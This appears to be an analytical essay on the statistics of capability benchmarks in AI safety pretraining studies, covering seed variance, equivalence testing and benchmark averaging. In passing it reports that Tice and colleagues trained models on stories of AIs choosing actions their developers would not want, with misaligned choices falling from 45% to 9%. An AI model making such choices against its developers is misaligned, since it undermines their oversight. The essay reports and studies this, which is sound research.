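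Switching to bits-per-byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks. It raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC-Challenge. Researchers could rescore the released safety checkpoints this way.

A more sensitive score isn't always more useful. On CommonsenseQA, bits-per-byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 5.5 to 41.9, yet decision accuracy fell slightly, from 68.7% to 65.7%. Bits-per-byte also ignores the wrong options, so it can improve when a model assigns every option a higher probability but is no better at choosing between them. Style is a particular concern in safety comparisons, because a model trained on textbook-like rewrites may give higher probabilities to answers in textbook prose without knowing any more facts.

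Some real differences are also too small to matter. If a model's probability for each correct answer fell from 90% to 88%, the change would be easy to detect on a test with thousands of questions, but the model would still choose every answer correctly. A researcher who reported this as a loss of capability would be technically right but would mislead most developers.

Dismissing every loss that leaves accuracy unchanged would be equally risky. A small model near the floor of the curve may show no drop in accuracy, while a larger model on the steep part could lose several points from a similar change in loss. Researchers who use bits-per-byte therefore need an equivalence margin in units that developers understand. For example, they could estimate how much more training the safer model would need to match the baseline's score, and then ask whether a developer would pay for it.

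## How much would the scores move if nothing but the random seed changed?

Even a benchmark that suits small models can show a gap that has nothing to do with the safety intervention. A different set of equally hard questions would give the same model a slightly different score, which is called item sampling error. The random seed also affects the score. It is an arbitrary starting number that the training software uses to set the model's initial parameters and shuffle its training text. Repeating the training run with another seed produces somewhat different scores, and the spread of those scores is the seed variance.

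Researchers can estimate item sampling error from a single test result, but measuring seed variance requires training the model again, which few safety researchers can afford.

### Error from a limited number of questions

If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model's score will usually lie within two standard errors of the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If two models' scores have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

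Maini and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, so applying the formula to their results means assuming the usual test sizes. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists 11,313 questions for TriviaQA, 1,319 for GSM8K and 14,042 for MMLU. WinoGrande's makers withhold the test answers, so testers normally use its public validation set, which has 1,267 questions.

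On GSM8K, the raw-data baseline scored 7.0%, with a standard error of √(0.070 × 0.930 / 1,319), or 0.70 points. The model with rephrasing, refusals and moral education scored 4.7%, with a standard error of 0.58 points. The gap of 2.3 points is 2.5 times its standard error of 0.91 points. The table repeats the calculation for the four benchmarks with the largest changes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Change from raw data (points) | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
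|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | −1.9 | 0.63 | −3.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | −2.3 | 0.91 | −2.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | +1.4 | 0.54 | +2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | +3.1 | 1.95 | +1.6 |

If two models were equally able, their scores would differ by more than about two standard errors less than 5% of the time. By that rule, the losses on TriviaQA and GSM8K and the gain on MMLU are statistically significant, but the gain on WinoGrande is not, even though it is the largest change in points. The changes on the other five benchmarks are smaller than one standard error.

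However, making nine comparisons increases the chance of at least one false alarm. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so a difference here must exceed about 2.8 standard errors to count as significant. Only the loss on TriviaQA is that large.

The formula also errs in the other direction, because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Both models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores. For a small gap, the standard error of the gap is about √(d / n), where d is the fraction of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If d were 30% on WinoGrande, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the gain would be 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.6. Maini and colleagues publish only total scores, so finding d would mean retesting the released checkpoints.

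The simpler formula gives a standard error of about 0.56 points for the nine-benchmark average, so the 95% interval around the observed gain of 0.1 points runs from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 1.2. OpenBookQA, which has only 500 test questions, contributes more than a third of the variance.

All of these errors concern the particular models that Maini and colleagues trained. With enough questions, a tester could measure the gap in performance between the two models almost exactly, but still wouldn't know whether the intervention caused it, because two models trained on identical data with different seeds would differ too.

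### What repeated training runs show

Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the initial parameters. These models are larger than Maini and colleagues' but score similarly on several of the same benchmarks, so the spread in their scores is a reasonable first guess for the safety models. The table gives the seed deviation (the standard deviation of scores between seeds, averaged over checkpoints) beside the standard error from the limited number of questions.

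| Benchmark | Mean score of the ten models | Seed deviation (points) | Standard error from limited questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| PIQA | 76.9% | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| TriviaQA | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MMLU, answer letters | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, full answers | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

In the table, the standard deviation across seeds is about equal to the standard error from item sampling for TriviaQA and GSM8K, and larger for MMLU with answer letters. Switching MMLU to full answers more than halves the deviation across seeds. Madaan and colleagues observe that seed deviations are generally well below the 95% intervals for item sampling error, but they are comparing one standard deviation with almost two standard errors.

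A researcher judging whether a training recipe lowers scores has to allow for both kinds of error. With one model per condition, the standard error of the gap becomes √(SE₁² + SE₂² + 2s²), where s is the seed deviation. If the seed deviations in the table also held for Maini and colleagues' models, the loss on TriviaQA would shrink from 3.0 standard errors to 2.1, the loss on GSM8K from 2.5 to 2.1, and the gain on MMLU from 2.6 to 1.4. None of the three would then be statistically significant after correction for nine comparisons.

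This combined figure somewhat overstates the error, because seeds differ partly in which questions each model happens to get right, and the formula for item sampling error already counts some of that variation. If only these nine question sets matter, the seed deviation alone is the better measure. By that measure, the losses on TriviaQA and GSM8K are again at least three standard errors. Of the changes in Maini and colleagues' table, these two look most like real effects.

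That conclusion relies on seed deviations measured on 7-billion-parameter models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) examined models closer in size to the safety models, with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. Across eight seeds, scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores on the other multiple-choice tests, which included PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC, varied by 1 to 3 points. Scores on tests with generated answers varied more, by 3 to 5 points on most and by 8 or 9 on two that require extracting facts from documents.

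Allen-Zhu concludes that only differences larger than these fluctuations are statistically meaningful, and cites the fluctuations as a reason to compare model designs on artificial tasks instead. The two studies measure variation in different units, which makes Madaan and colleagues' figures look much smaller. Among eight runs with normally distributed scores, the best and worst typically lie about 2.8 standard deviations apart. If Allen-Zhu's figures are gaps between the best and worst runs, 1 to 3 points correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35 to 1.05 across seeds. Madaan and colleagues' 0.41 on PIQA and 0.80 on ARC-Challenge both lie between those values, so the studies roughly agree about multiple-choice tests.

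The two studies agree less about generated answers. Allen-Zhu's usual range of 3 to 5 points implies a seed deviation of about 1.1 to 1.8, at least twice Madaan and colleagues' figure for TriviaQA. A deviation that large would make the safety model's losses on TriviaQA and GSM8K unremarkable, whereas by Madaan and colleagues' figures they would look real. The comparison is loose, because Allen-Zhu's suite doesn't include GSM8K, and some of its tests repeat the source text and question in the prompt, so they rely less on recall.

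### Initial parameters and data order

Madaan and colleagues kept the order of the training text fixed. A safety study can't do this, because removing or adding documents changes the text the model trains on at each step. If data order itself had a large effect, their figures would understate how much scores vary by chance in a safety study.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies the initial parameters and the data order, separately and together, in models of 300 million parameters, with five runs for each condition. The final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but changing either one alone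 seems to produce most of the variation. Allen-Zhu likewise found substantial variation with the data order fixed.

A researcher can't remove seed variance by giving every condition the same seed. Even if Maini and colleagues' four models began with identical parameters, training on different texts would soon have made those parameters diverge. The resulting gap in their scores would reflect both the content of the texts and chance variation in each run.

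### Averages over several benchmarks

An average is usually steadier than its parts, because a lucky result on one benchmark partly cancels an unlucky result on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models benefit from a short first phase of training on artificial symbol strings. Across three seeds, the baseline averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on the main benchmarks, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. Adding the first phase raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the baseline varied by 1.6 points, and the effect of the first phase ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9, so a single run could have suggested that it either hurt or helped grammar.

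*ReScraper* (2026) is a closer parallel to a safety comparison because it compares two versions of web text. It reports five training runs on each corpus for models of 400 million parameters. The composite benchmark score averaged 15.4 on the first corpus and 14.2 on the second, with deviations across seeds of just under 0.4 points. Every run on the first corpus beat every run on the second. The main results, which use one run per corpus, show a gap of 1.4 points, slightly more than the 1.2 between the five-run averages. Small models can therefore reveal a difference of about one point between corpora if the runs are repeated.

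Four runs of one recipe typically span about 2.1 times the standard deviation across seeds (the seed deviation). Maini and colleagues' four averages span 0.8 points, which chance alone would often produce if the average had a seed deviation of about 0.4 points. Sam and colleagues' four averages, for interventions that began at different points in training, span 1.6 points. For chance to easily explain that spread, the seed deviation would have to be about 0.8 points, three times the value in the study of symbol strings. That is possible with a different set of benchmarks, but dismissing the gap as noise would require evidence.

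Scoring the probability of the correct answer makes benchmarks more sensitive to differences between corpora, but its effect on seed variance is less certain. Madaan and colleagues divide each mean score by its standard deviation across seeds and get much higher ratios with probabilities than with accuracy, such as 1,641 against 199 on PIQA. But random guessing would earn most of a PIQA score on either measure. The ten models gave the correct option an average probability of 51.7%, when an even split would give it 50%. After subtracting those 50 points from both means, the ratio is about 53 for probabilities and 70 for accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, subtracting the chance score still leaves probabilities ahead, by about 26 to 17.

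### Can training be stable while scores vary?

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. They cite recent work, including van der Wal's, suggesting that training dynamics are "surprisingly stable across seeds". This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu, who describes academic-scale comparisons as dominated by noise.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with every model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined both the initial parameters and the order of the data. They found that language modelling is largely stable across seeds. Larger models consistently beat smaller ones on the tests that any of them could do, and models of every size learned in similar phases at similar points in training. Their internal representations of grammar and meaning also developed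 similarly.

None of this shows that final scores agree to within a point. The accuracy plots show only the median and the interquartile range, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs. When van der Wal and colleagues looked for unusual runs, they rescaled the scores at each model size to have a standard deviation of one, which removed the size of the spread in points. All the models performed at chance level on WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, so those results are little evidence of how seeds affect models that score above chance on those tests.

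Individual answers varied a good deal between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between models trained with different seeds using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After the early part of training, κ settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, that would mean two models chose the same option on about 62% of questions. Two such models can still have equal accuracy if each correctly answers the same number of questions that the other gets wrong, but those numbers rarely match exactly.

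Van der Wal and Allen-Zhu therefore measure different things, and both can be right. Models trained with different seeds can follow the same course of learning and still finish two points apart on WinoGrande. That consistency in learning supports Tice and colleagues' main result, in which examples of good conduct reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and no seed study of ordinary benchmarks suggests swings that large. The same consistency offers much less support for reading anything into the one-point difference between the average capability scores of the baseline and the filtered model.

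The error bars in Tice and colleagues' safety results show the variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions. This measures how sensitive one trained model is to its prompt, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different random seed.

*PolyPythias* also reports that two of its ten models with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and drops in performance. Both finished well below the other eight, although all ten used the same recipe. If either had been the only model trained with a safety intervention, the intervention would have appeared to reduce capability.

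A similar accident could have affected Tice and colleagues' largest losses. Their model with good-conduct documents throughout pretraining scored 11 points below the baseline on both PIQA and ARC-Easy, a far larger gap than ordinary seed variance would produce. Two other versions received the documents only late in training, starting from checkpoints that the baseline had also passed through, so an unlucky pretraining run can't explain their losses. One of them still scored 8 points below the baseline on PIQA, which suggests that the documents, or the training that followed, lowered that score. Both late versions lost only 2 points on ARC-Easy, so the 11-point loss there may have come from using the documents throughout or from an unlucky run.

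Fine-tuning can also produce bad runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test. Before discovering this, they had spent several weeks building new training corpora to fix differences smaller than that 7.7-point range. A standard deviation describes such results poorly because most runs score close together and an occasional one scores far lower. The 7.7-point range can't be applied to pretraining, which differs too much from fine-tuning, but variation from fine-tuning is still relevant because Tice and colleagues' capability scores come from models that had been through both.

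### Why a non-significant gap does not show equality

Suppose that a researcher trains one model with an intervention and one without, and that each score has a seed deviation of s. The variance of the gap is s² + s² = 2s², so its standard deviation is √2 × s. The 95% interval around the observed gap is

± 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ ± 2.8s

If s is 1 point, the interval extends 2.8 points either side, so identical scores for two models would be compatible with a true loss or gain of up to 2.8 points. This is a best case because it assumes that the researcher already knows s. One run per condition gives no estimate of s, and estimating it from a few extra runs would widen the interval.

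A significance test starts from the assumption that the intervention has no effect and rejects that assumption only if chance would rarely produce so large a gap. In this example, an intervention that truly lowered scores by 2 points would produce a significant gap in about 29% of experiments, and one that lowered them by 1 point would do so in about 11%. A researcher who trained each model once would therefore usually find "no significant difference" even if the intervention did modest harm.

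Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against a gain as large. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, the researcher can claim equivalence when the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. Noise widens this interval, which makes equivalence harder to claim.

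For two single runs, the 90% interval extends about 2.3s on either side of the gap between their scores. If s is 1 point, even identical scores couldn't establish equivalence within a margin of 2 points. Equivalence within 1 point would require s to be below about 0.43, and if s were just below that, the scores would still have to match almost exactly. More runs would narrow the interval.

A developer who cares only about lost capability can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the interval excludes any loss larger than the developer would accept. A large improvement would pass this test but fail an equivalence test.

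Whether the result from Maini and colleagues would pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin depends on the seed deviation of their nine-benchmark average, which they don't report. If it is 0.25, as in the study of symbol strings, the 90% interval around the gain of 0.1 points runs from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.7, and the result would pass, at least for these nine question sets. If it is 0.5, the interval runs from a loss of 1.1 to a gain of 1.3, and the result would just fail. On TriviaQA, the observed loss of 1.9 points exceeds the margin, so the result would fail whatever the seed deviation.

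## Does the verdict depend on which benchmarks are averaged?

An average of several benchmarks can pass an equivalence test that one of those benchmarks fails, so the verdict can depend on which benchmarks are averaged. Tice and colleagues' experiment is a better case for studying this because some of its losses are large enough to see on single benchmarks.

Tice and colleagues had a language model write thousands of short scenarios in which an AI system must choose between two actions, one of which its developers would not want. For 2,671 of these scenarios, two cheap commercial models then wrote documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film synopses, about an AI facing a similar choice. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in a matching set.

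Tice and colleagues added each set of synthetic documents at one of three times. Some models received the documents throughout training, and others only in midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. A third group received them after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens that were half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining text. The researchers also added the good-conduct set to a corpus they had filtered with a word list to remove discussion of AI, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining data.

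All the models then went through the same post-training and were tested on seven benchmarks. MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA are familiar. IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit, PopQA tests recall of facts about people and things, many of them obscure, and CUTE tests whether a model can identify the letters in a word. The table gives the scores in percent and the published averages.

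| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49 |
| + good conduct, throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 45 |
| + good conduct, midtraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47 |
| + good conduct, extra stage | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47 |
| + bad conduct, throughout | 51 | 80 | 37 | 54 | 65 | 9 | 26 | 46 |
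| + bad conduct, midtraining | 53 | 84 | 36 | 58 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 48 |
| + bad conduct, extra stage | 52 | 85 | 38 | 63 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 49 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 48 |
| Filtered + good conduct, throughout | 53 | 84 | 24 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 47 |
| Filtered + good conduct, midtraining | 52 | 79 | 34 | 69 | 64 | 9 | 32 | 48 |
| Filtered + good conduct, extra stage | 52 | 79 | 36 | 64 | 63 | 9 | 31 | 48 |

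Tice and colleagues ran these tests mainly to check that differences in their alignment results didn't come from differences in ability. The scores are adequate for that purpose, since a model that gets half of such questions right can probably understand a choice between two actions. They also conclude from the scores that alignment pretraining carries no notable safety tax, with an average loss of 2 to 4 points when the documents are present throughout, but that conclusion depends much more on which benchmarks are averaged.

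### What the average conceals

When Tice and colleagues added good-conduct documents to the unfiltered corpus throughout training, the ARC-Easy score fell from 85% to 74% and the PIQA score from 66% to 55%, while IFEval stayed at 62%. The average loss was 11 points on ARC-Easy and PIQA, 2 points on the other five benchmarks, and 4.6 points on all seven. The baseline had scored 16 points above chance on PIQA, and 11 of those points were lost. Rescaling every benchmark so that chance scores zero raises the average loss on all seven to 6.8 points.

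This loss becomes the published 4 points when the averages, 49.3% and 44.7%, are rounded to 49% and 45%. The seven scores behind each average are also rounded, but given these scores and the published averages, the true gap must be between 3.6 and 5.0 points. It is probably close to 4.6, since rounding errors in 14 scores mostly cancel.

The choice of tests makes a much bigger difference. Tice and colleagues used seven benchmarks, which give 35 possible sets of three. The average loss is 1 to 3 points in the ten sets with neither ARC-Easy nor PIQA, 4 to 6 in the twenty with one of them, and 7.3 to 9 in the five with both. Depending on which three benchmarks they used, researchers could have called the same two models nearly equal or clearly unequal.

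Singling out ARC-Easy and PIQA after seeing the results is no fairer than singling out IFEval. The two largest losses in any table are likely to be partly due to chance, so 11 points probably overestimates how much the documents would lower those scores in a second run. The average over all seven benchmarks avoids this bias, but it treats a large loss in one ability as equivalent to small losses in several, and a developer may not consider them equivalent.

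Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta that Tice and colleagues tested for comparison, also averages 45%. But few users would find it interchangeable with the altered model, because it scores 17 points lower on IFEval, 10 higher on PIQA and 9 higher on CUTE.

The average also doesn't show a loss on MMLU. Both models that received the good-conduct documents late score 47%, against the baseline's 53%. This 6-point gap is roughly ten times the standard error expected from a test of about 14,000 questions. Tice and colleagues describe MMLU and IFEval as "largely consistent" and infer that their method does not obviously harm factual recall, which is fair for the model that received the documents throughout and scores 51%. The late versions matter in practice because Tice and colleagues recommend late insertion as a way to avoid retraining a model from the beginning, and report that it gives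 a slightly higher average.

The results differ again for the filtered models. The table below shows how adding good-conduct documents changed the average score, comparing each model with the one trained on the same corpus without them.

| Corpus and timing | All seven | ARC-Easy and PIQA | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, throughout | −4.6 | −11.0 | −2.0 |
| Unfiltered, midtraining | −2.1 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
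| Unfiltered, extra stage | −1.9 | −2.5 | −1.6 |
| Filtered, throughout | −1.1 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Filtered, midtraining | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Filtered, extra stage | −0.1 | −2.5 | +0.8 |

On the filtered corpus, adding the documents throughout training raised ARC-Easy and PIQA by a point each but lowered GSM8K from 35% to 24%. A researcher who tested only GSM8K would have found a severe loss in that case, but no loss, or even a small gain, from adding the documents late in training on the unfiltered corpus. With only ARC-Easy and PIQA, adding the documents throughout training would have looked harmful on the unfiltered corpus and harmless on the filtered one.

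A broad average is therefore the safer summary, provided that the individual scores appear beside it. For the filtered corpus, the average supports the claim that late insertion barely reduces capability. For the unfiltered corpus, having the documents present throughout still lowers the average by 3.5 to 5.3 points when any one benchmark is left out, so no single test accounts for the whole loss between these two models.

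By contrast, the sign of Maini and colleagues' result depends on which benchmarks are averaged, but the change stays small. Their model trained with rewritten text, refusals and moral education scored 0.1 points higher on average than the baseline. Leaving out WinoGrande turns that gain into a loss of 0.3 points, while leaving out GSM8K instead raises it to 0.4.

The two studies also disagree on the four benchmarks they share: MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. On these, Maini and colleagues' model loses an average of 0.35 points, and Tice and colleagues' model loses 7.25. The floor effect on MMLU and GSM8K limits how much Maini and colleagues' model could have lost, but their baseline scored high enough on ARC-Easy and PIQA for a large loss to show. Most of the difference between the studies must therefore come from something other than the choice of benchmarks.

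### A corpus tuned on the tests

Tice and colleagues' main explanation is that DCLM, the open web corpus they trained on, had been substantially optimized for MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. Developers can optimize a corpus this way by training models on several candidate versions and keeping the version whose models score best. Tice and colleagues suggest that DCLM sits at a local optimum, where most small changes to the mixture lower scores on the benchmarks used to choose it. The added documents had not been selected this way.

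If that is right, the losses should be concentrated on those four benchmarks. Bad-conduct documents should lower scores about as much as good-conduct ones, since neither set was selected for benchmark performance, and the losses should be smaller when a model is trained on fewer of either kind. The table gives the average changes relative to training on the same corpus without the documents.

| Documents added | Four tuned benchmarks | Other three |
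|---|---|---|
| Good conduct, throughout | −7.3 | −1.0 |
| Good conduct, midtraining | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Good conduct, extra stage | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Bad conduct, throughout | −4.3 | −2.0 |
| Bad conduct, midtraining | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Bad conduct, extra stage | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Good conduct, throughout (filtered) | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| Good conduct, midtraining (filtered) | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Good conduct, extra stage (filtered) | −1.3 | +1.3 |

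The pattern mostly fits, with the tuned benchmarks doing worse than the others in eight of the nine comparisons. On the unfiltered corpus, the losses on the tuned benchmarks also shrink as the documents are added later and in smaller numbers. The most striking case is PIQA, where the three models with good-conduct documents score 55%, 58% and 63%, and their counterparts with bad-conduct documents score 54%, 58% and 63%. The moral content of the documents is therefore probably not what lowered those scores.

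However, the filtered corpus also came from DCLM and should have been about as vulnerable, but PIQA hardly fell there and rose by 4 points in one case. Three of the four tuned benchmarks are also multiple-choice tests, while IFEval, PopQA and CUTE all require generated answers, so a loss of skill at multiple-choice questions would produce much the same table. GSM8K, the one tuned benchmark with generated answers, could separate the two possibilities, but it fell by 5 points in one unfiltered model and rose by 1 to 3 in the other five.

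Maini and colleagues' results also fit this explanation poorly. Their baseline used FineWeb-Edu, one of the web corpora that SmolLM2's developers compared by benchmark scores, yet adding a lot of synthetic text barely changed the average score. Perhaps their textbook-style rewrites resembled the text that benchmark tuning favours, whereas documents about AI systems resisting temptation did not.

If the explanation is correct, the measured losses may overstate the loss of general ability, because the baseline had an unusual advantage on the affected tests. The losses would still be real, since a developer who trains on a tuned corpus would give up that advantage by adopting safety pretraining.

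### Data order and chance

The second explanation is that adding documents throughout training changed the order of all the others. If so, gains and losses should be scattered across the benchmarks, with no particular link to tuning or to the content of the documents. The filtered model's isolated loss on GSM8K looks like an accident of this kind. The 11-point loss on ARC-Easy may be another, since the equivalent bad-conduct model lost only 5 points.

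Reshuffling can't explain the late losses, because those models had the same pretraining as the baseline. Both good-conduct versions lost 6 points on MMLU, while their bad-conduct counterparts and the filtered models lost at most 1 point. A general effect of unselected text should have affected the bad-conduct and filtered models too, so neither of Tice and colleagues' explanations fits the MMLU result well.

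Without repeated runs, Tice and colleagues can't distinguish an unlucky run from a real interaction between the documents and the corpus. Under either explanation, the damage happened in base training, so the affected models should already score lower before post-training. A loss that appeared only after post-training would suggest that the added documents had changed how the models responded to it.

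### Practice at multiple-choice questions

Tice and colleagues also included multiple-choice practice questions in midtraining and repeated them as conversations during post-training. Such practice teaches a model some facts, but it also teaches the skill of choosing between options, which can raise scores across many subjects.

*LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024) tries to separate the two. It describes training DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, on 1,024 machine-written questions in the style of ARC-Easy, a school science benchmark, and testing it on MMLU. The model scored 37.9%, compared with 39.3% when trained on MMLU-style questions. The paper treats the 1.4-point difference as evidence that training on practice questions teaches subject matter. But measured from the 25% chance level, training on school science questions raised the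 score about nine-tenths as much as training on MMLU's own subjects.

The gains can be far larger than the differences at issue in safety pretraining. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), the open model Mistral-7B scores 60.0% on ARC-Challenge. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the benchmark's training questions raises this to 66.3%, and a method that also trains on wrong answers raises it to 81.2%. On HellaSwag, the first method raises the score from 83.2% to 84.7%, and the second raises it to 96.3%. A few thousand school questions can't contain much of the science that the model lacked, so most of the larger gain probably comes from the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones.

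Some of that discrimination is possible without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that language models beat chance on ARC and MMLU when they are given only the answer options. Sometimes a model infers the question from the options, and sometimes it uses the fact that one option is more specific than the rest.

Training on practice questions can make a real loss easier to see in a safety comparison, because it can raise scores above chance. Tice and colleagues' baseline scores 53% on MMLU, and practice may be part of the reason. Maini and colleagues' models score near 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Practice can also hide a loss, if the questions restore facts that a filter removed or if test-taking skill makes up for missing knowledge. Giving every model the same practice keeps the comparison fair but doesn't prevent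 either effect.

Practice could also make a model appear to lose knowledge if the added documents weakened what the practice had taught. The PIQA scores give some reason to suspect this. Tice and colleagues' baseline has four times as many parameters as Maini and colleagues' but scores 66% on PIQA, while the smaller model scores 77%. Llama 2 7B scores only 65% under Tice and colleagues' conditions. Tice and colleagues also chose a sampling temperature for each benchmark, which matters only when a model generates text. Their models therefore probably had to write out a choice instead of having each option scored by its probability. A model can know which of two household methods works and still fail to write out the right choice.

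It would also be surprising if the fall on ARC-Easy reflected a loss of science knowledge. *Improving Question Answering with External Knowledge* (2019) explains that the benchmark's makers ran two simple programs on a large set of exam questions, one that retrieved relevant text and one that used words that tend to occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge, and the rest became ARC-Easy. Each ARC-Easy question can therefore be answered by at least one simple program, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens should have kept most of the necessary associations.

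Bias toward certain answer positions could also contribute. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found this bias in every model it tested on MMLU, even with five solved examples in the prompt. The favoured position differed between models of the same family, so two models with equal knowledge could get different scores.

Tice and colleagues' appendix gives some evidence against this explanation. They measured how often each model picked the first option on their alignment questions. The unfiltered baseline had the strongest bias toward it, both before and after post-training, and the models whose PIQA scores fell were less biased. This evidence is indirect because they had chosen prompts that kept the bias low, and because a model may behave differently on PIQA's questions about household tasks.

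Tice and colleagues already have models that could help explain the gaps on PIQA and MMLU. To test whether good conduct survived further training, they trained their post-trained models on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. If this closed the gaps, the added documents had probably weakened a skill that is easy to restore. If the gaps remained, lost knowledge would be a more likely cause, and scoring the full text of each answer option could test for it directly.

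## Do tests of recall and free-form answers agree with multiple-choice tests?

A model that has lost knowledge should do worse when it has to answer without seeing any options, but multiple-choice tests can miss this loss. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Auckland, Canberra, Jakarta and Suva. A model with only a vague memory of the answer may choose Canberra because it associates the other three cities with other countries. To answer without options, it has to give Canberra a higher probability than any other answer, including Sydney.

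Scores on free-form answers also depend on more than knowledge, because a strict grading program may reject a correct answer written in the wrong form. When free-form and multiple-choice tests disagree, the model may have lost knowledge or may only have changed how it writes.

### Splitting the nine benchmarks by format

Only two of the nine benchmarks that Maini and colleagues used, TriviaQA and GSM8K, require free-form answers, so they make up two-ninths of the average. The table lists them separately from the other seven.

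| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Average of the two free-answer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 49.0% | 35.2% | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Safest data only | 49.2% | 34.6% | 5.7% | 20.2% |
| With rephrasing | 50.1% | 33.0% | 7.7% | 20.4% |
| With refusals and moral education | 49.7% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 19.0% |

Between the first row and the last, the multiple-choice average rises by 0.7 points and the free-answer average falls by 2.1. These changes nearly cancel in the published average, but weighting the two formats equally would give a loss of 0.7 points. Assuming the usual test sizes, the last model answers about 215 fewer trivia questions and 30 fewer arithmetic problems correctly than the baseline.

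The evidence for the losses on TriviaQA and GSM8K is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the gain on the seven multiple-choice tests. Those two losses looked more like real effects than any other change did after allowing for seed variance. WinoGrande accounts for 3.1 of the 5.1 points that the multiple-choice tests gain in total, and a gain of that size on WinoGrande could easily be chance.

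However, the two free-answer scores fell at different steps. Adding rephrased text to the safest data lowered TriviaQA by 1.6 points but raised GSM8K by 2.0, to its highest score in the table. Adding refusals and moral education then lowered GSM8K by 3.0 points and raised TriviaQA by 0.3. If the interventions had made the models generally worse at producing answers, both scores should have fallen at the same step, so the two losses more likely have separate causes.

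Loss of detail in rewriting can explain at most part of the lower TriviaQA score of the model trained on rewrites. The printed excerpt of the Duluth rewrite, for example, lacks the place and the year, which a quiz question might ask for. But the model trained only on the safest data never saw the passages that Maini and colleagues rewrote, in any version, and it still scored higher. A model should learn at least as much from a rewrite with few facts as from no passage at all, unless the rewrite replaces something more informative. The rewrites therefore probably displaced text that was richer in facts.

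Displacement could also explain the drop in the GSM8K score, because refusals and moral essays contain little arithmetic. Or the refusal dialogues may have changed how the model ends an answer, so the grading program no longer found the number. The model is unlikely to have lost points by refusing to answer, since arithmetic word problems give it little reason to refuse, and the TriviaQA score did not fall when the refusal dialogues were added.

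Free-answer tests do not always show larger losses than multiple-choice tests. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the largest losses were on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Easy and PIQA. Scores on PopQA, a recall test, stayed between 9% and 11%, which is too low to show much of a loss.

### An advantage that comes mostly from TriviaQA

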